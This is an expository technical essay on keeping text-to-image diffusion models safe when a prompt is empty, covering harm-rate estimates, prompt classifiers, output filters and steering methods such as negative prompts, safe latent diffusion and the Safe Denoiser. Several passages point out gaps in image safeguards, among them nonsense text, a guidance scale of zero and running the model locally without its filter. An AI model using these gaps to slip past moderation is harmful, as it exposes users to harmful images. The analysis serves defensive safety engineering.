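Suppose 1 in 1,000 images in the unconditional distribution is harmful. Someone who generates 20 images without a prompt then has about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful one, and a million images would include about 1,000 harmful ones. If the rate were 3%, the share that LAION's makers flagged, the chance would be 46% and the million images would include 30,000 harmful ones.

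It is reasonable to treat this as a rare accident. Few people have a reason to leave the prompt empty, and anyone who wants harmful images will get them far more often by asking for them, judging by the 18% to 29% rate that Friedrich and colleagues got from adversarial prompts. Unconditional sampling is also an inefficient way to get a particular kind of harmful image, because the user cannot control what appears.

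A service makes an unconditional draw when a user leaves the prompt blank, and also when it replaces a rejected prompt with an empty string. If it handles 100 million requests and rejects 1% of them, the rejections alone produce a million draws. A fault that loses the prompt before it reaches the model would add more. Some of the people who receive these images may never have asked for anything objectionable, and no one could tell from a log of their prompts what they saw.

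For someone running a model at home, the accident reading seems right. For a large service the second reading is stronger, because even a low rate produces many harmful images, and the worst may be illegal. The service can also measure its own rate easily. If 3,000 independent unconditional images include no harmful ones, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would flag about 30 of the 3,000, which a person would have to check.

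## Why a prompt classifier cannot judge an empty prompt

A service can check a prompt before it generates anything, which takes far less computation than generating a picture and then discarding it. This makes sense for most requests, because the text largely determines what the picture will show. With an empty prompt, whether the picture is harmful depends on the random starting noise, which is not part of a prompt classifier's input.

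### From word lists to language models

The simplest prompt classifier is a list of forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of prompts that lead to harmful pictures, reports 92.9% accuracy for a keyword list on its own prompts. In some categories, such as drug crimes, a single keyword caught about 90% of the prompts. Accuracy was lower in categories that a short list covers poorly. An empty prompt has no words, so it never matches the list.

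A text classifier is a language model that developers train on labelled examples. It scores the whole text, so it can flag a sentence whose words are individually harmless.

Other checks use the embedding, the vectors that the generator's own text encoder produces. *InGuard* (2026) averages the vectors of all tokens and passes the average to a small network with separate outputs for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. *SafeGuider* (2025) scores only the vector for the marker that the encoder puts at the end of the text. The encoder adds this marker even when the user types nothing, so an empty prompt still gets a score.

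Language models can check a request against a written policy. OpenAI runs such checks before a request reaches the image model and refuses requests that fail them, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compared several classifiers at settings where each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On nudity-related prompts from real users, a text classifier caught 11%. Latent Guard, an embedding check, caught 20% with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn embeddings back into readable text, caught 50%. The text classifier's score was the same for all five generators because it uses nothing from the generator.

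### How CGCE checks and repairs a prompt

Many systems repair a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, train a small classifier on 1,000 pairs of prompts written by a language model. Both prompts in a pair describe much the same scene, but only one contains the unwanted concept. For nudity, they describe the concept with five words, which go through the same text encoder as the user's prompt. The check then works as follows:

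1. An attention layer compares each token of the prompt with each concept word and gives the pair a weight.
2. The largest weight for each token becomes its importance, and the classifier combines the tokens into one vector according to these importances.
3. A small network turns the vector into a probability that the prompt contains the concept.
4. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the embedding goes to the image model unchanged. If it is higher, the program shifts the embedding in the direction that lowers the probability, mostly at the important tokens, and repeats this until the probability is low enough or a step limit is reached.

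One or two shifts are usually enough. The classifier detected over 99% of more than 3,000 nudity prompts from four benchmarks. It also flagged 7.2% of harmless photo captions with one text encoder and 11.3% with another. These false alarms do little harm because the program only edits the prompt, and image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed.

CGCE would always give an empty prompt the same probability, because the empty string always has the same embedding. That probability is likely to be low, since the prompt doesn't mention nudity, and the output would then be an ordinary unconditional sample.

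A false alarm would have a curious effect. The program would shift the prompted embedding away from nudity but leave the null condition alone, so the guidance formula would become

e = e_null + s (e_repaired − e_null)

The difference is no longer zero, so guidance would now push the picture away from nudity. An incorrect classification could therefore protect the user better than a correct one.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a similar method, PromptSan, in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*. It also leaves a prompt unchanged if a text classifier classifies it as harmless. Otherwise, one version adjusts the embeddings of the tokens that contribute most to the harmful score, over ten steps. The other appends a suffix of 20 tokens trained to make harmful prompts produce safe pictures.

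In pictures generated from 4,703 user prompts, a detector found 659 exposed body parts with unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 with the first version and 38 with the second. The 659 include 151 bellies and 108 armpits, so the total is not a count of obscene pictures. An operator could add the suffix to every request, so that even an empty prompt would contain some text. But Xie and colleagues trained the suffix to work alongside harmful text, and its effect on its own could be quite different.

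*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) also sends a prompt straight to the base model if a classifier labels it benign. In all three designs, the repair step runs only if the text looks harmful.

### The argument

The case against relying on a prompt classifier has three premises:

1. The verdict depends only on the text.
2. All empty prompts are the same text.
3. The images that a model generates from that text differ in harm.

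Every empty prompt gives the classifier the same input, so it must allow all of the resulting images or block all of them. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, blocking a million empty prompts stops about 1,000 harmful images and 999,000 harmless ones. Blocking at random doesn't help, because blocking half of the requests stops half of the harmful images and half of the harmless ones.

A prompt classifier gives any fixed text a single verdict, whichever image the generator produces from it. That verdict is almost always right for "a bowl of fruit", where nearly every image is harmless, and for an explicit request, where nearly every image is harmful. An empty prompt is harder to judge because it draws on everything in the training data, so its images can be either.

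Still, a classifier that can't separate the images can protect users by blocking them all. Let r be the harmful share, H the damage a harmful image does and B the benefit of a harmless one. Blocking is better on balance if

r · H > (1 − r) · B

With r at 1 in 1,000, refusing is worthwhile only if a harmful image does more than 999 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That threshold is probably low, because someone who typed nothing didn't ask for any particular picture, so B is probably close to zero. Refusing empty prompts therefore seems the obvious choice for a service that only turns text into pictures. It may be a bad choice for an image editor, because users often have good reasons to upload a picture without any text.

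### When the verdict depends on more than the text

Word lists, text classifiers and embedding checks use only the prompt's text, so each gives every empty prompt the same verdict. A classifier that also examines an uploaded picture can give different verdicts on two edits without a prompt if the pictures differ. OpenAI describes a monitor of this kind, which checks all the text and images in a request.

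A monitor that checks both text and picture still gives one verdict for each combination, while the output varies with the noise. But a picture usually narrows the range of likely outputs a great deal, so a single verdict is less often wrong. When the user supplies neither text nor a picture, nothing the monitor checks narrows that range.

A detector that works during sampling might seem to escape the premise as well, because it can respond to the noise. The one that Li and colleagues built does not escape it when the prompt is empty. It compares the network's internal activations with the prompt, H_prompt, and under the null condition, H_null:

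D = H_prompt − H_null

The detector takes the average and typical size of D for each channel at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score. With ordinary prompts, it caught 98.5% of the user prompts, compared with 11% for the text classifier on the same set. When the empty prompt is also the null condition, D is zero at every step, so the risk score is the same whatever picture is forming.

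### When the prompts are not the same text

The second premise is true of the empty string but not of degenerate prompts in general. A classifier may well allow one nonsense string and block another, because they are different texts. But if neither string has much effect on the picture, its decisions have almost nothing to do with what the user receives.

At a guidance scale of zero, the prompt has no effect on the image. Whether the classifier approves a harmless description or blocks a harmful one, its verdict is unrelated to what the model would have drawn.

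The argument holds whenever the classifier's verdict is independent of the image. This is true when all the prompts are identical, and also when different prompts all lose their effect.

A prompt classifier can also run too early. If another safety measure then replaces a rejected prompt with an empty string, the classifier has checked text that the image model never receives. An operator can fix this by checking the model's exact input immediately before sampling.

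### Harmless text and harmful pictures

The third premise is that images from an empty prompt differ in how harmful they are. The closest controlled evidence for this comes from prompts that contain text. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a benchmark of 4,703 real user prompts, to test a method that steers sampling away from harmful content. Xie and colleagues later tested PromptSan on the same prompts.

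Schramowski and colleagues found the prompts by searching Lexica, an online collection of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 terms such as "suffering", "nudity" and "vandalism". They took the prompts behind up to 250 pictures for each search and removed duplicates. Lexica matches the search term to the picture, so a prompt could enter the benchmark without containing the term or anything like it.

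An automatic tool for detecting toxic language flagged only 1.5% of the prompts. A prompt's toxicity correlated weakly with the harmfulness of its pictures, at 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Schramowski and colleagues then generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They checked each image with two classifiers, one for exposed genitalia and one for a wide range of other content.

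| Category | Images flagged as inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Shocking content | 52% |
| Violence | 43% |
| Hate | 40% |
| Self-harm | 40% |
| Sexual content | 35% |
| Harassment | 34% |
| Illegal activity | 34% |
| All prompts | 39% |

Some of these are false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag roughly 9% of acceptable pictures. If the classifiers also miss none of the unacceptable ones, the true overall rate of unacceptable pictures is (0.39 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 33%.

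I2P directly supports the third premise, because the same prompt often produced both appropriate and inappropriate images. Three of the prompts shown by Schramowski and colleagues produced inappropriate images 20%, 60% and 80% of the time. For the 20% prompt, a classifier that blocks it is wrong about 80% of the images, and one that allows it is wrong about the other 20%.

The rates can't be applied to empty prompts. Schramowski and colleagues chose the prompts because earlier pictures from them had matched harmful search terms, so 39% is far above the rate for random user prompts. The prompts also average about 20 tokens and can suggest violence or nudity without toxic language, as in one for a painting of "the four horsewomen of the apocalypse".

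Li and colleagues' detector caught nearly all of the nudity-related I2P prompts they tested, so those prompts do affect the model in a recognisable way, and text classifiers miss many of them because they interpret the text poorly. Better classifiers can correct this, but they can't help with an empty prompt, because it contains no text to interpret.

A second experiment by Schramowski and colleagues is closer to the empty prompt because its text specifies less. For each of 50 countries, they generated 100 images from the country's name followed by "body", which could mean anything from a medical chart to a nude. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. Of the 100 training images that best matched each phrase, an average of 22% showed explicit nudity, and for Japan 90% did. The training data seem to have determined what the text didn't specify. An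 empty prompt specifies even less, but it doesn't mention a body, so there is no reason to expect rates this high.

Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, give a general definition of the mismatch. Harm amplification occurs when

H(image) > H(text) + τ

where H is a harm score and τ is a margin that the operator chooses. An empty prompt should have the lowest possible text score, so almost any clearly harmful image from it would count.

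Hao and colleagues applied the idea to 497,157 prompts from people testing generative models, with four unfiltered images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 2.1. One version of their method groups prompts by text score and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the image scores in each group. This helps find the worst images, but about 5% of each group will exceed the threshold however safe the model is. An operator who wants to know how often empty prompts produce harmful images needs a fixed threshold.

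### Refusing, replacing or rewriting

The simplest fix is for the software to refuse an empty prompt, including a missing prompt or one made only of spaces. Users can still bypass this check with nonsense text or a guidance scale of zero.

Services differ in whether their documentation allows an empty prompt. Adobe's *Firefly API (V3)* requires a prompt of 1 to 1,024 characters, which rules out an empty string but not a single space. AWS's *Stable Image Core request and response* also requires a prompt but gives its minimum length as 0. It lists separate error messages for a blocked prompt, a blocked input image and a blocked output image. OpenAI's *Create image* requires a prompt of at most 32,000 characters but does not give a minimum or describe what an empty prompt does.

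Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, makes the prompt optional for inpainting and sets its default to an empty string. Uploading a picture without text is therefore normal use, and refusing such requests would break the product.

A service could instead replace the empty prompt with a default, such as "a mountain lake at dawn". The model would then draw from a narrow and mostly harmless range of pictures. The default has to be specific, because a word like "image" fits practically every picture in the training set and the prompted prediction would probably stay close to the unconditional one. A default also doesn't help with nonsense text unless the service can recognise it.

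If a language model rewrites every request as a full description, the null condition may never be the user's input, and even a nonsense string can become a clear prompt. For one Black Forest Labs model, Cloudflare documents an option that expands short prompts before generation. The option is on by default, but customers can turn it off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt into a researched and planned image. Neither company says in these documents what happens to an empty prompt.

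Rewriting an empty prompt gives a classifier something to judge, but only if the classifier checks the new text. Even then, the rewritten prompt may not reach the image model intact or affect the image. A guidance scale of zero discards it just as it would the original, and a later safety measure can still blank it. Customers may have no way to notice these changes. OpenAI's image service doesn't return a revised prompt for its current models, so customers can't compare what they typed with what the model received.

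## Filters that inspect the finished image

An output filter classifies the finished image, so a picture gets the same result whether its prompt was empty or explicit. Operators can therefore use the same filter on unconditional images without adjusting it. A prompt classifier returns the same result for every empty prompt, but an output filter can block one unconditional image and allow the next because the image changes with the starting noise.

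Some filters also take the prompt as input, and an empty prompt weakens them. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on 500 harmful images. It flagged 43.0% of them when given both the image and the prompt, but only 14.6% when given the image alone, which is the relevant case for unconditional images.

### Comparing an image with 17 concepts

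Stable Diffusion's original checker uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes the rule in one line: the checker flags any image that is close to at least one of 17 stored concepts. In steps:

1. CLIP's image network turns the finished picture into a vector, v.
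2. The program computes the cosine similarity between v and each stored concept vector u_k, which is v · u_k / (‖v‖ ‖u_k‖). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It compares each similarity with a threshold for that concept.
4. If any similarity is above its threshold, the program flags the picture and shows a black image instead.

Take a picture with v = (3, 4) and two concepts, (4, 3) and (4, −3). The similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 0. With both thresholds at 0.9, the first concept triggers the filter. (Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of components, and the similarities are usually much lower.)

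This calculation does not use the prompt. The list of concepts covers sexual content, so a picture of a killing can be far from all 17 vectors and pass. Because one match is enough to trigger the filter, each concept on the list also gives a harmless picture another chance to be flagged.

Schramowski and colleagues did not use this checker in their I2P experiments because they considered its false positive rate too high for their purposes. They still thought it suitable for warning users and withholding doubtful images.

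*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three filters on 400 generated images. Two people labelled each image safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from an earlier research project, Unsafe Diffusion, on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. Agreement counts misses and false alarms together, and it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe images. If 59% of the 400 images were safe, a filter that never flagged anything would have matched the built-in checker's score.

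### Filters built on vision-language models

Newer filters are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Developers usually fine-tune a general model for moderation. According to Zhu and colleagues, LlavaGuard v1.2 builds on a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma 2 on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. The operator gives the model an image along with a question or a written policy, and the model answers.

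A filter needs a number that an operator can compare with a threshold, and a language model provides one before it picks a word. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, used LlavaGuard this way to check the results of their method for erasing concepts. They asked whether a picture showed recognisable anatomy and computed

m = ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for each answer. If these are the only two answers, the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 0 means 50%, a margin of 1 about 73% and a margin of 2.5 about 92%. A higher required margin gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

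The main advantage of a written policy over a fixed list of vectors is that an operator can cover a new kind of harm by describing it in the question. Stable Diffusion's checker would need another stored vector and a threshold for it.

### Accuracy for different kinds of harm

Filters have been tested most on sexual content, but even there the figures vary. *KidsNanny* (2026) introduces a moderation system for children and compares it with existing filters on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a public benchmark. ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 score of 76.68%. F1 is high only if a filter catches most harmful images and most of the images it flags are harmful. ShieldGemma 2's own developers had reported 64.2% for the same category. It is reassuring that the higher figure came from a competitor, but the 12-point gap shows how much results depend on the details of the test. *KidsNanny*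 suggests the threshold, the wording of the question and the choice of test images as possible causes.

*Going PLACES* (2026) gives a less favourable result. Participants in a project on image safety in the Global South submitted generated pictures that they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2 scored each picture for three categories of harm, and 55.5% counted as safe because all three scores were below 0.5. The filter detected violent or graphic pictures most easily and did worst on sexually explicit ones, which is surprising because most filters target that category. Participants may have applied a stricter standard than the filter's developers, in which case the result would reflect that disagreement as much as a failure of detection, though people who receive such pictures would still object to them.

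The most detailed breakdown by category is for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model not built as a filter. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used it to judge generated images and checked its judgments against those of 20 volunteers. The model and the volunteers chose among four labels: not relevant, safe, partial violation and full violation. Kil and colleagues compared the model's label with the majority's on the 328 images that had at least three human votes.

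| Category | Same label of four | Same label after merging "safe" and "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.7% | 93.0% |
| Violence | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Illegal activity | 60.5% | 88.4% |
| Self-harm | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Disturbing content | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Hate | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Shocking content | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Harassment | 45.0% | 70.0% |

Each row is based on about 40 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The overall pattern still makes sense, because nudity and blood are visible, while a picture of two people in a corridor shows harassment only because of what one is doing to the other.

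The model caught 32 of the 34 images that people had labelled full violations. But it gave that label to 85 images, so only 37.6% of those labels were correct. The other 53 were among the 294 images that people had labelled differently, a false positive rate of 18%. The test concerned harmful subjects, so many of the 294 were probably borderline, and the rate for ordinary pictures should be much lower.

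A second test by Kil and colleagues suggests that the model's scores are also coarse. They had it rate the safety of both images in 672 pairs, each with one safer image, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the scores differed, the safer image got the better score 94.7% of the time. Counting ties as errors lowered accuracy to 41.8%, because more than half of the pairs were tied.

### What NudeNet flags by mistake

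Many studies of image safety count nudity with NudeNet, an open-source detector of exposed body parts that open-source moderation systems also use widely. Xiang and colleagues describe its errors in an appendix. In one test of their modified model, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but none of them showed recognisable explicit anatomy under the team's stricter rule. The false alarms included male torsos, covered people, suits of armour, puppets, blurs that looked like censorship and abstract textures that vaguely resembled skin.

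Xiang and colleagues' rule required a sufficient margin from LlavaGuard on two differently worded questions, plus either a high margin on the anatomy question or a confident NudeNet detection. On 83 images with clear labels, it caught 15 of 19 explicit ones and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. They chose the thresholds on these same images, so the rule may do worse on others. Missing about a fifth of explicit images is reasonable for counting clear cases but poor for protecting users.

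The choice of detector can greatly change the measured rate of nudity. On images that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from ordinary nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of cases and the stricter rule flagged 35.6%. Part of this gap comes from the threshold. Xiang and colleagues ran NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45. Kil and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8 to offset false alarms, but NudeNet still mistook swimwear and sports clothing for nudity. These errors will also affect any future measurement of how often an empty prompt produces nudity.

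### Most alarms can be wrong

Suppose that 0.5% of images are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. For a million images:

| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter reduces the harmful share of the images that users receive from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,950. Yet only 4,500 of its 24,400 alarms are right, or about 18%. In general, with r for the harmful share, R for the share of harmful images that the filter catches and F for the share of harmless images that it flags,

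share of alarms that are right = r R / ( r R + (1 − r) F )

Because harmless images are so much more common, the false alarm rate F affects the share of correct alarms far more than the detection rate R does. Catching 95% of harmful images instead of 90% raises that share only to 19%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% raises it to 69%. If only 1 image in 1,000 is harmful, the original filter's alarms are right about 4% of the time.

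Few published tests include enough harmless pictures to measure F this precisely. Zhu and colleagues used 200, and several filters flagged none. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At 1.5%, a filter would still produce three times as many false alarms as there are harmful images in the example.

With an empty prompt, though, a false alarm does little harm. The user hasn't described a picture, so the service can discard the flagged one and draw another from new noise. At the rates in the example, it would need 1.025 attempts per request on average, and the user would probably never notice. If the user had asked for a family portrait at the beach, a false alarm would block the picture they wanted. A service could therefore use a much stricter threshold for empty prompts than for ordinary ones, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe images. Redrawing may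 not work for an edit without text, because an uploaded picture that triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again.

The largest services can hardly have people review every alarm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. At that volume, a filter with a 2% false positive rate would block roughly 80 million harmless images a week. If 1 in 100,000 images at a service of that size came from an empty prompt, and the rates in the example applied, the filter would check 200 harmful unconditional images a week and miss 20.

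### Incoherent pictures and unlisted harms

The tests described so far mostly use photographs or images generated from prompts, whereas unconditional images can be incoherent, especially if they come from a fine-tuned model whose unconditional prediction is damaged. *InGuard* notes that a filter may need adapting even when it moves from natural to generated images. On incoherent images, a filter could err in either direction. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet labels images safe when they have collapsed into noise. This is a problem for researchers because a broken model looks safe, although the label is correct for a live service because noise is harmless. A filter can also make the opposite error and flag a meaningless picture, as with the skin-like textures that Xiang and colleagues describe.

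One result hints that false alarms may be more common without text. In a test that tries to bring nudity back with no text input, NudeNet flagged 19.5% of cases from Xiang and colleagues' model, compared with 1.7% for ordinary prompts. Their stricter rule flagged none in either test. The no-text test doesn't use random noise, so the 19.5% is not an estimate for ordinary unconditional samples. An operator who samples the null condition to measure its harm rate would also get its false-alarm rate once people had checked the flagged images.

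The filter's list of categories is a harder limit. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model behind its Moderation API checks images for self-harm, sexual content and violence. It checks only text for hate, harassment, instructions for illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. Checking the user's prompt can partly compensate for this, but an empty prompt contains no text to check, so no part of the system checks specifically for those harms. An explicit image of a child might still be flagged as sexual content, but the flag would not distinguish it from ordinary nudity, which is far less serious. The document's accuracy figures also cover only text.

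Zhu and colleagues tested harms that most filters don't list. Their 500 pictures, which included diagrams of dangerous procedures, forged records and fake login pages, were harmful because of what someone could do with them. Given only the image, LlavaGuard flagged 1.6% of them, ShieldGemma 2 5.6%, ImageGuard 20.4% and Shieldstral 44.0%. ShieldGemma 2 also flagged 5.5% of the harmless controls, so its flags were practically useless for identifying this kind of harm.

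A filter can cover such harms if the operator describes them. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, caught 62.6% when Zhu and colleagues gave it a broad safety policy. It caught 90.8% when they split the question into separate conditions for each way a picture can assist harm. It flagged none of the 200 controls in either case.

These misses matter less for an empty prompt than for a malicious one. A convincing forged record needs specific names and figures, and an unconditional sample is very unlikely to contain readable text that anyone could use. Hateful symbols and copies of private photographs are a greater concern, since either can do harm even if nobody requested it.

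### Filters on personal computers and in hosted services

An output filter is a separate program that runs after the image model, so anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without the filter. Xiang and colleagues, for example, needed pictures of a celebrity with the face changed and tried an OpenAI image service. Its output check rejected their first request and its input check rejected a reworded one, so they made the pictures with a version of Stable Diffusion on their own hardware.

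A filter on a personal computer therefore won't stop someone who wants harmful images. It can still protect a person who accidentally leaves a prompt blank, if the software turns it on by default and the person leaves it on.

In a hosted service, the company runs the model and sends back only the picture, so users cannot remove the filter. The company can also combine it with a check on the prompt. OpenAI measured the two checks separately for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which it released in April 2026. It wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, ran them through the model, and had an automated grader judge each result ten times. It then ran both checks on the images that the grader found to violate OpenAI's policy. It tested both the standard and thinking modes this way.

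| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

For ordinary requests in standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 violating images that the image check missed. But it can't tell harmful unconditional images from harmless ones. If the service allows empty prompts, only the image check is left, and the share of violating images that reach users would rise from 3.9% to 12.7% in standard mode and from 12.5% to 23.1% in thinking mode. The image check alone would still catch most violating images in both modes.

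These estimates assume that the image check does as well on unconditional images as on the test images. It might do better, because people wrote the test prompts to get past the safeguards, and an accidental nude is probably easier to recognise. It might do worse if it receives the prompt along with the picture, because an empty prompt could weaken it as it weakened Llama Guard 4. OpenAI does not specify whether the check receives the prompt. It also gives no false positive rate, so outsiders can't work out what share of the check's blocks are right.

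The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives results by category but doesn't separate the two checks. For the larger of its two models, 0.52% of the adversarial prompts about sexual content led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The figure was 0.64% for violence and gore, 1.13% for self-harm and 2.86% for wrongdoing, which includes non-violent crimes. The low figure for sexual content is encouraging because web datasets are known to contain a lot of it. But the safeguards blocked 89.1% of those sexual prompts, and an unknown share of those blocks came from checking the prompt text.

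## Steering the unconditional prediction during sampling

An output filter can only discard a harmful picture after the model has finished it. Steering methods change the denoising steps, ideally so that the harmful picture never forms. When the prompt is empty, a steering method helps only if it changes e_null or adds something to it. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely with prompts, and for most methods the only evidence of what happens without a prompt is the formula.

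### Negative prompts

A fixed negative prompt still works. In the standard rule, e = e_neg + s (e_prompt − e_neg), an empty prompt makes e_prompt equal to e_null, and collecting terms gives

e = e_null + (s − 1)(e_null − e_neg)

The bracketed term pushes the sample from the unwanted concept toward the average of the data. At a guidance scale of s = 7.5, this push has strength 6.5. At s = 1 it is zero, and the user gets an ordinary unconditional sample. At s = 0 the rule returns e_neg, which would produce the unwanted concept unless the software skips guidance at that setting. An operator who relies on a negative prompt therefore has to keep the scale above 1.

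Other versions of the rule still steer away from the negative prompt at s = 1 when the main prompt is empty. One adds the difference to e_null instead of e_neg, which gives e_null + s (e_null − e_neg) and reduces to e_null at s = 0. Choi and colleagues describe another version that gives the negative prompt its own scale, λ. With an empty main prompt, it becomes e_null + λ (e_null − e_neg) for any value of s.

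### Safe latent diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues built safe latent diffusion (SLD) to push only where the picture seems to be heading toward something inappropriate. The operator describes the unwanted content in a text, by default a list of 20 terms that runs from hate and nudity to theft and vandalism. With e_S for the prediction under that text, the rule is

e = e_null + s [ e_prompt − e_null − μ (e_S − e_null) ]

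The factor μ has a separate value for each component of the noise estimate. Where e_prompt − e_S is below a small threshold, μ is k |e_prompt − e_S|, capped at 1, and elsewhere it is 0. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a k between 100 and 3,000 and a threshold between 0 and 0.03. (Their printed equation has a maximum where their explanation describes a cap.)

With an empty prompt the rule reduces to

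e = e_null + s μ (e_null − e_S)

so SLD also keeps pushing. Take e_null = (1, 0), e_S = (2, 0) and s = 7.5. The first component of e_null − e_S is −1, which is below the threshold, so μ is 1 there and the result is (−6.5, 0). But if e_S is (0, 0), the first component of the difference is +1, μ is 0, and the result is plain e_null. The comparison has a sign, so SLD acts on some components and leaves others that differ just as much.

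The guidance scale s and the length of SLD's optional warm-up matter more without a prompt. Because s multiplies the whole bracket, setting it to zero switches SLD off. The warm-up is a number of initial steps without safety guidance, which preserves the composition the prompt describes. An empty prompt describes no composition, and those first steps help determine the picture's subject, so a long warm-up reduces protection without any benefit.

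Add-ons that improve SLD on written prompts may not improve it when the prompt is empty. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes one that adjusts the strength of the correction at each step. On 1,000 adversarial prompts for nudity, it cut the share of unsafe pictures from 88.1% with SLD alone to 16.9%. But part of its input is e_prompt − e_null, which is zero for an empty prompt, so it would have less information for choosing the strength.

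### Changing the prompt's embedding

SAFREE, a method from 2024, works on the text. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the program looks for unsafe tokens in the prompt, shifts their embeddings away from a set of unsafe concepts, and then applies ordinary guidance:

e = e_null + s (e_filtered − e_null)

An empty prompt has no unsafe tokens, so filtering leaves its embedding unchanged. The bracketed term is then zero, and the user gets an unconditional sample. Kim and colleagues also say that SAFREE uses negative prompts for nudity. If an implementation puts such a prompt on the negative side of the guidance formula, it would still push the sample away from nudity, for the reason given above.

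*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the finished picture at each step, scores its safety with a classifier, and moves the prompt's embedding in the direction that raises the score. The same method could move the empty string's embedding, since the signal comes from the image. If the software moves only the prompt's embedding, the conditional and unconditional predictions would move apart, and guidance would amplify the correction. At s = 0, the correction would vanish because only the unconditional prediction is used.

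### The Safe Denoiser

Kim and colleagues presented the Safe Denoiser at NeurIPS 2025. It replaces the unconditional term itself, using example images to avoid instead of a text. Their theorem concerns the model's best guess at the clean picture, which follows directly from its noise estimate. Write E_data for the average of all training images that could lie behind the current noisy image x_t, and E_safe and E_unsafe for the same average over only the safe or only the unsafe images. Then

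E_safe = E_data + b (E_data − E_unsafe)

with

b = (Z_unsafe · p_unsafe(x_t)) / (Z_safe · p_safe(x_t))

Z_safe and Z_unsafe are the two groups' shares of the training data, and p_safe(x_t) and p_unsafe(x_t) are the probabilities of getting x_t by adding noise to an image from each group. So b is the odds that the image being generated is unsafe.

A two-point dataset is enough to check this. The safe image is the number 0, with weight 0.9, and the unsafe image is 10, with weight 0.1. The current noisy image has likelihood 0.2 under the safe image and 0.6 under the unsafe one.

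1. Weight times likelihood is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the safe image and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the unsafe one.
2. The probability that the unsafe image lies behind the noise is therefore 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25, and E_data = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.
3. The odds are b = 0.06 / 0.18 = 1/3.
4. The formula gives E_safe = 2.5 + (1/3)(2.5 − 10) = 0, which is the safe image.

The general proof works the same way. E_data is the weighted average of E_safe and E_unsafe, with weights in the ratio 1 to b, so (1 + b) E_data = E_safe + b E_unsafe, and solving for E_safe gives the theorem. If a sampler used the exact E_safe at every step, its pictures would come from the training distribution with the unsafe images removed and the remaining images in their original proportions.

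In guidance, the Safe Denoiser takes the place of the first term only:

predicted picture = E_safe + s (E_prompt − E_data)

With an empty prompt, the bracket is zero and only E_safe remains. The same is true at s = 0, so neither setting disables the defence. SLD and a standard negative prompt lack this guarantee. *SafeCFG* (2024) has the related aim of changing the unconditional prediction for harmful data but not for clean data.

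### Why a fixed weight is wrong

A negative prompt is crude even when it describes the unsafe images perfectly, because the standard rule with an empty prompt is then the theorem's formula with the constant s − 1 in place of b. In the two-point example, a weight of 6.5 gives 2.5 + 6.5 × (2.5 − 10) = −46.25, far beyond any image in the data.

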